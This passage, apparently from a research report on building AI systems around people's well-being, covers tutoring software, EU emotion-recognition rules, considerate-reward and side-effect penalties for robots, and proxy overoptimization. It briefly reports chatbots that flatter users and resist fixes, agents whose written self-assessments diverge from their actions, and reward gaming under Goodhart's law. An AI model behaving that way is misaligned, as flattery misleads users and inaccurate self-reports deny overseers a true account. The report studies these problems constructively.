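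The same two cases give some support to Anderson and colleagues' reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such fixes. OpenAI still replaced the model the next day. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't get a neutral assistant just by leaving out the instruction to agree, because the model already tended to flatter. They had to run each reply through a second step to remove the remaining praise and agreement. That works in an experiment, but a company would have to pay for the extra step on every message, and removing praise doesn't add the question about the other person's feelings that a better reply would have included.

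## Tutoring software: tracking how students are doing alongside what they learn

Tutoring software can check whether a pupil has learned something by setting a similar problem without help and recording whether the pupil solves it. Makers of chat assistants have no such quick way to find out whether a conversation did any good. Because learning is easier to measure than most primary objectives, builders of tutoring software can estimate how much learning would be lost by adding a well-being goal.

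### How the software picks the next exercise

Adaptive tutoring software keeps an estimate of what each pupil knows and updates it after every answer. In one classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, the estimate is the probability that the pupil has mastered a skill, such as adding fractions. The method allows for careless mistakes and lucky guesses.

In an invented example, the estimate for one pupil starts at 0.50. Pupils who have the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and pupils who lack it do so 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

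0.50 × 0.90 / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20) ≈ 0.82

The method then accounts for what the pupil learned from the exercise. If a tenth of the pupils who lack the skill pick it up each time they practise, the estimate rises to 0.84. After a wrong answer, it would have been 0.20. A simple system keeps setting fraction problems until the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.95. A more complex one predicts how much the pupil would learn from each available exercise and sets the one with the largest predicted gain.

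These estimates go wrong if the pupil uses a chatbot to answer. The pupil might then answer correctly 95% of the time whether or not they have the skill, so a correct answer would be no evidence of mastery. Software that doesn't allow for the chatbot would still raise its estimate to 0.84 and soon move the pupil on to work they aren't ready for.

### Where a well-being term would enter

Developers could add a well-being term to the score of each exercise, so that the software maximises predicted learning plus a weight times the predicted effect on well-being. But students answer surveys too rarely for developers to measure how a single exercise affects well-being.

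It is more practical to apply the well-being term to the difficulty policy, the rule that decides what success rate to aim for, when to offer a hint and how long a session lasts. A company can give different classes different policies for a school term, then compare test results and survey answers. It would choose between policies a few times a year, about as often as useful survey results arrive. Within the chosen policy, the software can keep picking exercises based only on how well they help students learn.

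### Why frustration is a poor target

A company that wants faster feedback might try to minimise frustration from minute to minute. The easiest way to do this is to set only problems the pupil can already solve, which teaches very little. Useful effort can feel unpleasant, and a pupil stuck on a hard problem may be about to learn something.

Research on tutoring systems suggests that boredom is more worrying than frustration. Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, studied learners in three computer-based learning environments. Boredom tended to last, and it was associated with poorer learning and with gaming the software, for example by clicking through the hints until the answer appeared. Frustration was less persistent and less strongly associated with poor learning.

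Confusion can even help students learn. In *Confusion Can Be Beneficial for Learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues had two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, contradict each other about scientific reasoning, and the learner had to decide who was right. The contradictions improved later test results only when they confused the learner. The researchers could assign the contradictions at random but not the confusion, so the learners who became confused may simply have been the ones paying attention. Learners' own reports of confusion hardly changed, so a pop-up question about how they felt would have missed most of the confusion.

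Weeks of frustration can still be harmful. A pupil who is stuck every evening may decide they are bad at maths and stop trying. Developers can address short-term and prolonged frustration separately, by having the software offer a hint after several failed attempts and ask pupils about anxiety every few weeks.

### When help makes work easier but teaches less

Pupils can also find their work easier because software does it for them. Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and 15% of the maths curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

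The Hechinger Report's *Does AI actually help students learn?* describes the procedure. Teachers first reviewed a lesson they had already taught. Pupils then practised with an ordinary ChatGPT-style assistant (GPT Base), a version that gave hints without giving away the answer (GPT Tutor), or no AI. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to these groups. Afterwards, everyone took a test without AI. The pupils went through this cycle four times, practising a different topic for 90 minutes each time.

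| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Judged by practice grades, the pupils without AI did worst. On the test, neither AI group beat them.

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch, and in the chat records many simply asked for the answer. Another possible cause is that GPT Base taught some pupils mistakes, since it solved only half the problems correctly and its method was wrong 42% of the time. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and also told it to give hints, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

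The pupils judged their own learning poorly. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the test when they hadn't. A company that relied on asking pupils something like "Did this help you learn?" would have had no warning about GPT Base.

A later set of experiments makes the crutch explanation more convincing. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. They gave the model every solution, so wrong answers were unlikely to explain any harm. After 11 or 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning, and participants did three more on their own. A control group did all the problems without AI. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a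 sign of giving up.

| Last three problems | Earlier AI help | No AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% |
| Skipped, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Solved, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped, second experiment | 10% | 7% |

The second experiment is more reliable because the researchers screened people with a short test before the help began. In the first, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check without being able to do fractions, so more participants with weak skills stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the gap in solved problems was 6 points, down from 17, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI help lowered unaided scores is therefore firmer than the evidence that it made people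 give up.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the last three problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the result. The participants were adults paid a flat fee, and they took the test within minutes. Irritation at losing the assistant may have caused some of the drop.

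Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are easier and harder to hand to a chatbot, as well as supervised and unsupervised work, and concludes that generative AI reduced both study time and learning. AI use was not randomly assigned, so this conclusion depends on the comparisons being fair.

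AI tutors designed for teaching can help students learn. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and the companies were testing their own products. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its rules barred it from giving answers and made it emphasise strategy and reflection.

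Under the UK government's product safety standards for schools in England, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, a product should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a pupil has made a genuine attempt. Letting pupils choose when to see the solution would be risky because, as Denton and colleagues point out, many are still developing the ability to judge when to rely on AI.

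### Few trials measure both learning and well-being

The studies above are mainly about performance. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) notes that the vast majority of research on digital and human tutors emphasises learning outcomes. Few trials appear to report both a proper test of learning and a measure of well-being, and two studies show how close existing trials come to doing so.

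The first study, by Tai (2024) and described in the same paper, involved 92 students learning English. Students with a voice-based AI tutor reported less anxiety in their sessions and more willingness to speak than students with human tutors. But this willingness was self-reported and doesn't show that they spoke better English.

The second, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), reports a randomised trial at several institutions of a mental-health app that people used for about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Positive feelings and the sense of belonging improved slightly more among users than in the control group, with standardised effects of about 0.04. Anxiety and academic self-efficacy (students' belief that they can succeed in their studies) did not change significantly. The app doesn't teach, and self-efficacy is a weak substitute for a test. Still, if an app designed for well-being has effects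 this small, maths tutoring software will probably not do much more for belonging.

Detecting small effects also requires large trials. To detect a difference of 0.10 SD in well-being, researchers need about 1,570 pupils per group if they assign each pupil separately. But schools usually have to assign whole classes, and classmates tend to resemble one another. If classes have 25 pupils and 5% of the variation in well-being lies between classes (an invented but plausible figure), each group needs about 3,450 pupils, or 138 classes, compared with about fifty classes in the entire Turkish trial.

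At least one research institute has planned to assess students' well-being alongside their learning. *AI Ethics*, a page from AI-ALOE, an American institute for adult learning and online education, describes plans to apply IEEE 7010 to the institute's teaching software. The team would choose from the standard's 128 well-being indicators and involve users once a first prototype exists. It could stop development if their feedback warranted it. The page gives no results.

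### What to ask pupils and how often

Answers to general questions about life satisfaction change too little to guide a tutoring product, so most of the questions should be about things the software can plausibly affect. The wording and intervals below are suggestions, and a school would need to test them with its own pupils.

| What to measure | Example question | Interval | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
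| Confidence | "Could you solve a problem like this tomorrow on your own?" | Weekly, followed by such a problem | Confidence can rise without skill |
| Workload | "Did this homework take time you needed for something else?" | Weekly, alongside minutes of use | Other subjects set homework too |
| Anxiety | "How nervous did you feel about maths this week?" | Every two to four weeks | Exams raise it whatever the software does |
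| Autonomy | "Did you have a say in what you worked on?" | Monthly | A choice between two dull tasks may count as a say |
| Sleep | "When did you fall asleep last night?" | Daily for one week each term | Pupils may not remember or want to tell |
| Belonging | "Do you feel that you belong in this class?" | Once a term | Depends mostly on classmates and teachers |

Because of what happened in Turkey, builders should measure pupils' confidence alongside how well they solve problems without help. If pupils predict that they will solve 80% of problems and then solve 55%, the builders should treat the 25-point gap as a fault, even though a survey of confidence alone would look excellent. A good tutor narrows the gap, which makes some pupils less confident for a while.

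The interval between surveys also matters because pupils who answer six questions every day will soon start clicking at random. The company can get averages for the whole group with much less effort from each child by asking each one only some of the questions and rotating them.

### Choosing between three difficulty policies

A company tests three policies for a year and compares each with schools that don't use its software. All the figures are invented. The last three columns show the learning effect plus the weighted well-being effect.

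| Policy | Learning (SD) | Well-being (SD) | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.30 | −0.12 | **0.276** | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Adaptive | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.256 | **0.24** | 0.22 |
| Easy | 0.15 | +0.06 | 0.162 | 0.21 | **0.27** |

The best policy depends on how much weight the company gives well-being relative to learning. Moving from the hard policy to the adaptive one lowers learning by 0.04 SD and raises well-being by 0.10 SD, which is worthwhile at any weight above 0.4. Moving from adaptive to easy lowers learning by a further 0.11 SD and raises well-being by only 0.08 SD, which is worthwhile only at weights above about 1.4. The adaptive policy is best at any weight between those two values, so the company doesn't need an exact one.

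Setting a floor on well-being leads to the same choice. If the school does not let average well-being fall by more than 0.05 SD, it must reject the hard option, and the adaptive option teaches more than the easy one.

But the adaptive policy's average of −0.02 could hide a large loss for some pupils. Suppose a fifth of pupils lose 0.30 SD and the rest gain 0.05 SD. The average is 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.8 × 0.05, which is −0.02. Perhaps the software sets a time limit, and pupils who read slowly run out of time before they understand the question.

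If the school applies the floor of −0.05 to each group separately, adaptive fails. Hard also fails, because its average is −0.12, so at least one group must be below the floor. If easy gives the slow readers +0.02 and the others +0.07, it passes, and the school would have to accept a learning gain of 0.15 instead of 0.26.

It could lose less learning by using the easy policy only for the slow readers and the adaptive policy for everyone else. Both groups would be above the floor. If each policy teaches both groups equally well, average learning would be 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about 0.24 SD. However, the slow readers would learn 0.11 SD less than their classmates each year, and they may already be behind. Finding out why they are unhappy would be better. Removing the time limit or reading the questions aloud might solve the problem without making the maths easier.

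Someone has to notice the group first. In a school with 100 pupils on the adaptive policy, a fifth is 20 children, and the margin of error on their average would be about ±0.44 SD, so a loss of 0.30 SD could be due to chance. With 400 such pupils from twenty schools, the margin would shrink to about ±0.10 SD and the harm would be clear. The company is therefore more likely to be able to detect the harm than any single school.

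### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Software could watch pupils' faces instead of asking them how they feel. Privacy International's *Studying under Surveillance* describes products already on sale, including one marketed as measuring pupils' interest from their eye and head movements, and headbands that scan the brain. In the European Union, schools generally can't use such tools to infer emotions.

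Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a gesture. Tiredness and pain count as physical states, not emotions. Software may also detect that a pupil is frowning, provided nobody uses the frown to infer how the pupil feels.

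Educational institutions include vocational schools and online courses, whatever the age of the students. Most of the examples in this table come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026). The last two rows apply the requirement for biometric data.

| Use | Banned? |
|---|---|
| A school uses emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest or attention | Yes |
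| A school tracks eye movements in an online exam to catch cheating | No, unless the system also detects emotions such as anxiety |
| Someone chooses a language app with emotion recognition outside school | No |
| A school requires its pupils to use that app | Yes |
| Trainee actors or teachers use emotion recognition in role play | No, if the results can't affect their assessment |
| Software infers emotions from the content of a pupil's written answers | No |
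| A pupil answers a questionnaire about anxiety | No |

Tutoring logs are harder to classify. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to systems that infer emotions from keystrokes. Tutoring software that inferred frustration from a pupil's typing rhythm would probably be illegal in a school. It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring frustration from a run of wrong answers and requests for hints, because the Act's definition of biometric data includes "behavioural characteristics". A cautious developer would use such a run to offer a hint without labelling the pupil as frustrated.

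The exceptions are narrow. The medical one covers therapeutic uses but not general monitoring of stress or burnout, and the Forum says it should apply only to certified medical devices. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not cheating or theft. In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec, a Polish researcher and privacy lawyer, adds that a general well-being dashboard for a class would not count as medical. That rules out a dashboard built from webcam footage but not one built from survey answers, which involve no biometric inference.

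There is some dispute about why the ban exists, which could matter as the technology improves. The Act's preamble cites the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition, and some commentators fear that the ban will lose its justification once the systems become accurate. Kupiec argues that the main reason is the power schools have over pupils, who can't easily refuse or contest a system's assessment of their feelings. On this view, even a perfectly accurate system should be illegal. The preamble partly supports him, since it also cites the imbalance of power.

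Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, but it isn't yet clear how strictly they will apply it. They had announced no action when the Future of Privacy Forum's overview, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, appeared around February 2026. Other parts of the Act apply to tutoring software even when it doesn't infer emotions. According to the European Commission, tools that grade pupils or track their progress are typically "high-risk", which brings further obligations for the companies that supply them and the schools that use them.

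### Rules on children's data

Asking pupils how they feel is legal in principle, but their answers are personal data about children. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an online service that relies on a child's consent needs a parent's agreement if the child is under 16, though countries may lower this age to 13. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from children under 13. Schools often have other legal grounds for processing data, so a company should check which ground applies before it writes the survey.

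England's *Generative AI* standards also limit how developers could collect and use well-being data. Suppliers should assess privacy risks during development, explain their data collection in language suited to the child's age, and store as little data as possible. They shouldn't use pupils' data for commercial purposes, including further model training, without confirming a lawful basis. Information they collect for monitoring and safeguarding must not serve any other purpose, so a company couldn't use its records of distressed pupils as a reward for training its tutor.

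Under the same standards, suppliers should not draw pupils into conversations about personal or emotional topics. A tutor that interrupted a fractions lesson to ask whether a child felt lonely would probably breach this, so the survey should be separate from the tutoring chat and preferably come from the school.

Yet under the standards, products should also detect signs of distress, including negative emotional cues in language or behaviour, phrases such as "no one will help", and sudden peaks in use at night. The product should then direct the pupil to human help and, where necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead. The EU's ban does not apply in England, and it would not cover a system that relied only on what pupils type. Such a system would miss pupils who don't write about their distress, and it would sometimes raise false alarms, for example when a pupil types a line from a poem.

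### What teachers should see and decide

Teachers need to know whether the software's help is working, and practice scores can't show this. Two pupils might each solve 90% of their exercises in a week and look identical on a dashboard that displays only practice scores. But one might have asked for full solutions to 5% of the exercises and then solved 85% of a short quiz without help, while the other asked for full solutions to 60% and then solved 45% of the quiz.

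Under the English standards, products should report how often pupils try to get the software to do their thinking for them, and how often it does so. Teachers should also see how long each pupil uses the product and how much the pupil engages with it on a personal level, but not what the pupil wrote. Adding results from a quiz taken without help to these reports would let teachers check whether the pupils in their class who use help heavily also learn poorly.

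Individual survey answers are best kept from the class teacher. Pupils who dread maths may well hide it if they expect their teacher to read their answers, and a teacher who knows could treat them differently. Teachers could see class averages instead, with a minimum group size of, say, ten pupils. But in a class of 25, the unhappy fifth from the earlier example would be only five children, too few to report separately. The school or the company therefore has to analyse such groups across many classes and tell teachers what it finds. Pupils should also know in advance that an answer suggesting serious danger will go to the safeguarding lead.

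Some decisions belong to the teacher because they depend on things the software has no record of. A pupil's slow week may be due to a bereavement, and a class may need easier work the day after a school trip. The teacher should be able to change the difficulty, postpone a deadline or give a pupil access to full solutions. *Generative AI* also calls for a time limit that pupils can't bypass but a teacher can override with a recorded reason.

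One teacher should not set the weight on well-being and the floor for each group alone, because they affect every class that uses the software. A school could decide them once a year with its teachers, parents and pupils, using a table like the one for the three policies. The company would supply the figures, which should include results for the groups that did worst.

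## Robots, vehicles and software agents that affect bystanders

A school can ask pupils about their tutoring software, but a pedestrian who steps into the road to get round a delivery robot will probably never contact the company that runs it. The company's records show only that the parcel arrived on time. The robot used the pavement because it was the fastest route, so improving its delivery times could make life worse for pedestrians.

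Companies may learn about such harm only when people are angry enough to act. *Toward Informed AV Decision-Making* (Zahedi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) cites a Paris referendum in which 89% of voters supported a ban on electric scooters. Researchers at Honda Research Institute expect delivery robots to add to the traffic on pavements, and doubt that safety functions alone will make people accept the robots. Votes and complaints come too rarely and too late to train a system, so builders need an estimate of bystanders' interests that the system can use before it acts.

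### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves behind

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add such an estimate to the reward of an agent, meaning any system that acts, such as a robot or a program. In their basic version, the agent does its task alone, and others then act in the surroundings it has left. For every step before the last, the agent receives α₁r₁, where r₁ is its ordinary reward. For the last step it receives

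α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here s′ is the final situation. Each value function V gives the total future reward that someone else can expect from that situation, and P(V) is the probability that this V is the right one. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's future rewards count. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ is zero and ignores its own reward if α₁ is zero.

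Builders need a set of plausible value functions with a probability for each, and the agent must be able to recognise when it has finished. Builders don't need to know how many people are affected or what each can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining realistic value functions through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they don't solve this problem. They warn that with wrong estimates, builders may believe that a policy supports well-being when it doesn't.

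In this method, "well-being" means expected future reward, which is closest to the desire theories. If the value functions cover only whether residents can reach their flats, the agent will keep the corridor clear but may still wake people with its warning beeps.

### A delivery robot and a lift

In an invented example, a delivery robot loses one point for each step it takes. Its shortest route takes 10 steps but ends with the robot blocking a lift, which makes the residents take 6 extra steps in total. A 12-step detour leaves the lift free. With α₁ and γ both equal to 1, the short route scores −10 − 6α₂ and the detour scores −12, so the robot takes the detour when α₂ exceeds one third.

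| Weight on residents' steps (α₂) | Short route | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −12 | Short route |
| 0.2 | −11.2 | −12 | Short route |
| 1/3 | −12 | −12 | Tie |
| 0.5 | −13 | −12 | Detour |
| 1 | −16 | −12 | Detour |

If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will need the lift, the expected loss falls from 6 steps to 3, and the robot takes the detour only when α₂ exceeds two thirds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a cautious version that uses the worst value function with any chance of being right, which counts all 6 steps and brings the threshold back to one third.

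Another version of the reward penalizes the robot for making others worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for making them better off. Suppose the robot could take one extra step to move a box that already adds 4 steps for the residents. The basic reward would make this worthwhile at any α₂ above one quarter, but under the penalty-only version the robot would leave the box where it was.

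### What the simulated agents did

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box, which required wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. The first agent could finish slightly sooner by leaving with the key, but then the second agent couldn't make its box.

With no weight on the second agent, the first left with the key. With a positive weight, it returned the key before leaving. At higher weights, it also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent, although the second could have fetched them just as easily or more easily. The two agents' combined reward was highest at an intermediate weight.

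In another experiment, both agents worked at the same time and the second followed a fixed routine. This required a different formula, which adds a share of the second agent's reward at every step.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
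| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, on the second agent's points. Letting the second agent go first moves 8 points from one agent to the other without raising the total.

The tiny weight needed here depends on the arbitrary choice to take 100 points from the second agent for failing to make its box. If it had lost only 10, it would have scored −33 with or without the key, and the first agent would have had no reason to return the key on its way out. Builders face the same difficulty with real people, whose gains and losses don't come in common units.

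Giving each person a separate weight creates another risk, because an agent that cares a great deal about one bystander can harm another. In one illustration, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that puts no weight on the owner crosses the garden, and one with a weight of 1 walks around it. At a weight of 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer route.

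The basic method can also reward an agent for never finishing. If the others will be badly off once it stops, the agent can delay the deduction by continuing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy will finish if finishing is possible, every step reduces its reward, and later rewards count as much as early ones. They also acknowledge that people rarely wait for a machine to finish before they act, though this nearly happens when a household robot works while the residents are out.

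### Preserving the agent's own options

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, limit side effects without estimating anyone else's interests. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers wrote the reward badly. Correcting the reward afterwards won't mend the equipment. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

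R(s, a) − (λ / scale) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R is the primary reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and the formula compares this with what it could expect after doing nothing. The scale normalizes the changes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent gets no reward for achieving the auxiliary goals, which are used only to measure how much an action changes what the agent could do later.

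Suppose the delivery robot's auxiliary goals are to reach each of three upper floors, worth 1 point each. Forcing the lift doors would save it 4 steps but break the lift, so all three values would fall from 1 to 0. With a scale of 1, the penalty is 3λ, and the robot does not force the doors if λ is above 4/3. The residents then keep their lift, even though nobody has measured their well-being, because the robot's auxiliary goals also depend on the lift.

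Turner and colleagues found that the method produced cautious, effective behaviour even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random. Random goals can work because breaking a machine or permanently blocking a corridor interferes with many possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents in simple test environments still earned their primary reward and avoided side effects, although nobody had specified what counted as a side effect.

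The two methods would treat the lift differently if the robot merely blocked it. The robot can still reach every floor because it can drive away at any moment, so attainable utility preservation gives little or no penalty for blocking the lift, and the robot takes the 10-step route. The table compares the methods in four situations.

| What the robot does | Considerate reward | Attainable utility preservation |
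|---|---|---|
| Breaks the lift | Counts the residents' loss if a value function includes the lift | Penalises the robot's lost options |
| Blocks the lift but can move away | Counts the residents' extra steps | Little or no penalty |
| Repairs a broken lift | Rewards the residents' gain | Penalises the change |
| Wakes residents by beeping | Counts it only if a value function includes sleep | No penalty |

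The formula penalizes the repair because it counts increases in ability as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), counting both helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. The paper also lists three weaknesses of the original method: developers must calculate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, have no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and get no guarantee about how often the agent will break a safety limit.

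Other researchers have tried to make systems consider people without learning their exact goals. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe it, Bussmann and colleagues (2019) have an agent estimate another agent's reward by calculating what it would receive itself in the other's place. This works poorly if the two have different goals, as with a robot that doesn't sleep and neighbours who do. Du and colleagues (2020) reward an assistant for increasing a person's ability to control their surroundings, which in some cases worked better than inferring the person's goal and helping them reach it.

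### Hypothetical cases for vehicles and care robots

IEEE 7010 takes a slower approach, in which people look for side effects and decide what to do about them. Its published applications to vehicles and care robots are hypothetical. Schiff and colleagues show a sample dashboard of indicators for autonomous vehicles but report no results from using one. In the introduction to their preprint, they promise hypothetical case studies of autonomous vehicles and healthcare robots, but they don't work through them in either the preprint or the published paper.

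The next table illustrates what such cases might include. The domains come from IEEE 7010, while the people and questions are invented.

| System | People affected | Domain | Possible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | Pedestrians | Community | "Do you feel safe crossing this road?" |
| Autonomous vehicle | Residents | Environment | "Does traffic wake you at night?" |
| Autonomous vehicle | Taxi drivers | Work | "How many hours did you work last week?" |
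| Care robot | Patients | Psychological well-being | "Can you decide when to get up?" |
| Care robot | Relatives | Community | "How often did you visit this month?" |
| Care robot | Nurses | Work | "Did you have time to talk to your patients?" |

Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, similarly suggest measuring whether people can go about daily life without fear of being injured by vehicles. As with crime, people may feel no safer even when accident figures fall.

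Benefits to passengers also need testing. *The well-being of Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) users under uncertain situations* notes that claims about lower stress and more leisure time rest mainly on theory. A passenger might read a book or watch the road and worry.

A patient with dementia who uses a care robot may be unable to answer a well-being questionnaire and may depend on the robot too much to complain. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), participants in community discussions worried about the physical and emotional safety of well-being robots, especially for vulnerable users such as children, and wanted developers to test the robots on a wide range of people. According to the paper, ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, doesn't appear to cover psychological or emotional safety and doesn't apply to medical devices. A robot that lifts someone without injury but leaves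 them feeling humiliated might therefore meet the standard.

### Tests with riders and drivers

Planning software for autonomous vehicles often penalises hard braking and sharp turns to make the ride more comfortable. Zahedi and colleagues try to go further by including the well-being of the rider and other road users in a vehicle's decisions. They point out that questionnaires and body sensors can be distracting or intrusive during a journey, so their model instead infers well-being from what it can observe.

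One autonomous vehicle model keeps running estimates of the rider's well-being and trust on scales from 0 to 1. After each encounter with another road user, it updates these estimates according to who gave way and whether the vehicle did what the rider wanted. A separate part of the model estimates the other road user's well-being.

To fit the model, the researchers showed 300 people simulator videos of rides on a self-driving scooter that met delivery robots on a pavement. Human operators had controlled the scooter's movements. The robot gave way in some encounters and the scooter in others. After each encounter, participants answered seven questions about their well-being in that situation and one about their trust in the scooter.

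Participants reported higher well-being when the robot gave way to them (by about 0.6 SD) and more trust in the scooter when it gave way to the robot (by about 0.45 SD). Both effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics. Well-being and trust were also higher when the scooter did what the participant had wanted. A scooter that lets others pass may therefore gain its rider's trust as well as help bystanders, though the participants were watching videos and were not under real time pressure.

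Zahedi and colleagues extended the model to choose actions by balancing the rider's well-being and trust against operating costs and the well-being of others. They report that the model predicts riders' states accurately and can guide a vehicle's decisions. But only riders answered the questionnaires, and the other road user was a robot, so the study didn't measure how a human bystander felt. The study's well-being score also describes a single encounter and includes trust in other road users, so it is much narrower than the broad instruments and less informative about stress or fatigue.

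In an earlier experiment, reported in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), participants rated whether another car had been considerate of their goals. Among cars that put some weight on their own goals, participants rated fewer encounters as considerate when that weight was higher. But they gave the worst ratings to a car that pursued only the human's reward. It sometimes failed to merge even after the human had moved out of its way, and its actions seemed random. The researchers think that people must find a car rational before they will find it considerate. Putting too much weight on bystanders' goals may therefore produce a vehicle that confuses them.

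### Software agents

A software agent can affect bystanders without taking any physical action. An assistant that schedules meetings for one employee might fill her colleagues' evenings with calls, and she could still rate its work excellent. In principle, builders could apply the considerate reward to such an assistant by treating everyone's calendar as part of the final situation and estimating how much each arrangement burdens the others.

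*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how AI agents take others into account as difficulties accumulate during a task. Across 120 runs, attention to others and coordination both became more common, though by different amounts. The agents' proposed actions showed different patterns from the assessments they wrote when prompted, so a builder who scored only the assessments could misjudge what an agent was about to do.

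The study recorded whether each kind of behaviour appeared but did not assess whether it suited the situation. An agent that emailed twelve colleagues to ask whether a meeting time was convenient might count as attentive, even if most of them did not want the email.

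## Testing whether people are better off, and catching a measure that has been gamed

A system trained to raise a well-being score will probably raise it, but a higher score doesn't show that anyone is better off. The score is a proxy, and under Goodhart's law it may stop tracking well-being once the system optimises it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) collects familiar cases of this problem, such as schools that teach to the test and researchers who publish many papers with results that others can't replicate.

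This can happen without anyone cheating. Braganza describes a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which no scientist changes their methods to get ahead. Less careful methods produce more papers, scientists with more papers train more of the next generation, and so careless methods spread. A company that keeps launching whichever version of its product scores best selects in a similar way, even if every engineer means well.

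### What a weak proxy delivers

Suppose builders can choose among thousands of versions of a feed. Each has a proxy score and a true effect on well-being. Both are normally distributed, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The builders keep the top 1% by proxy score, which means everything more than 2.33 SD above the average. The average score of those versions is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept:

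0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67 SD

Their average effect on well-being is the correlation times this figure:

0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 SD

Builders who took the proxy at face value would overestimate the benefit by a factor of more than three. These versions ranked highest mostly because of something other than well-being. The next table shows what happens if the builders are more or less selective.

| Share of versions kept | Average proxy score | Average well-being | Shortfall |
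|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 SD | 0.53 SD | 1.23 SD |
| Top 1% | 2.67 SD | 0.80 SD | 1.87 SD |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 SD | 1.19 SD | 2.77 SD |

The shortfall grows with stricter selection, but well-being keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that this happens if the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, and both the value and the noise are normally distributed. If real proxies were like this, optimising too hard would waste effort but would not lower well-being.

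### Why optimising harder can make things worse

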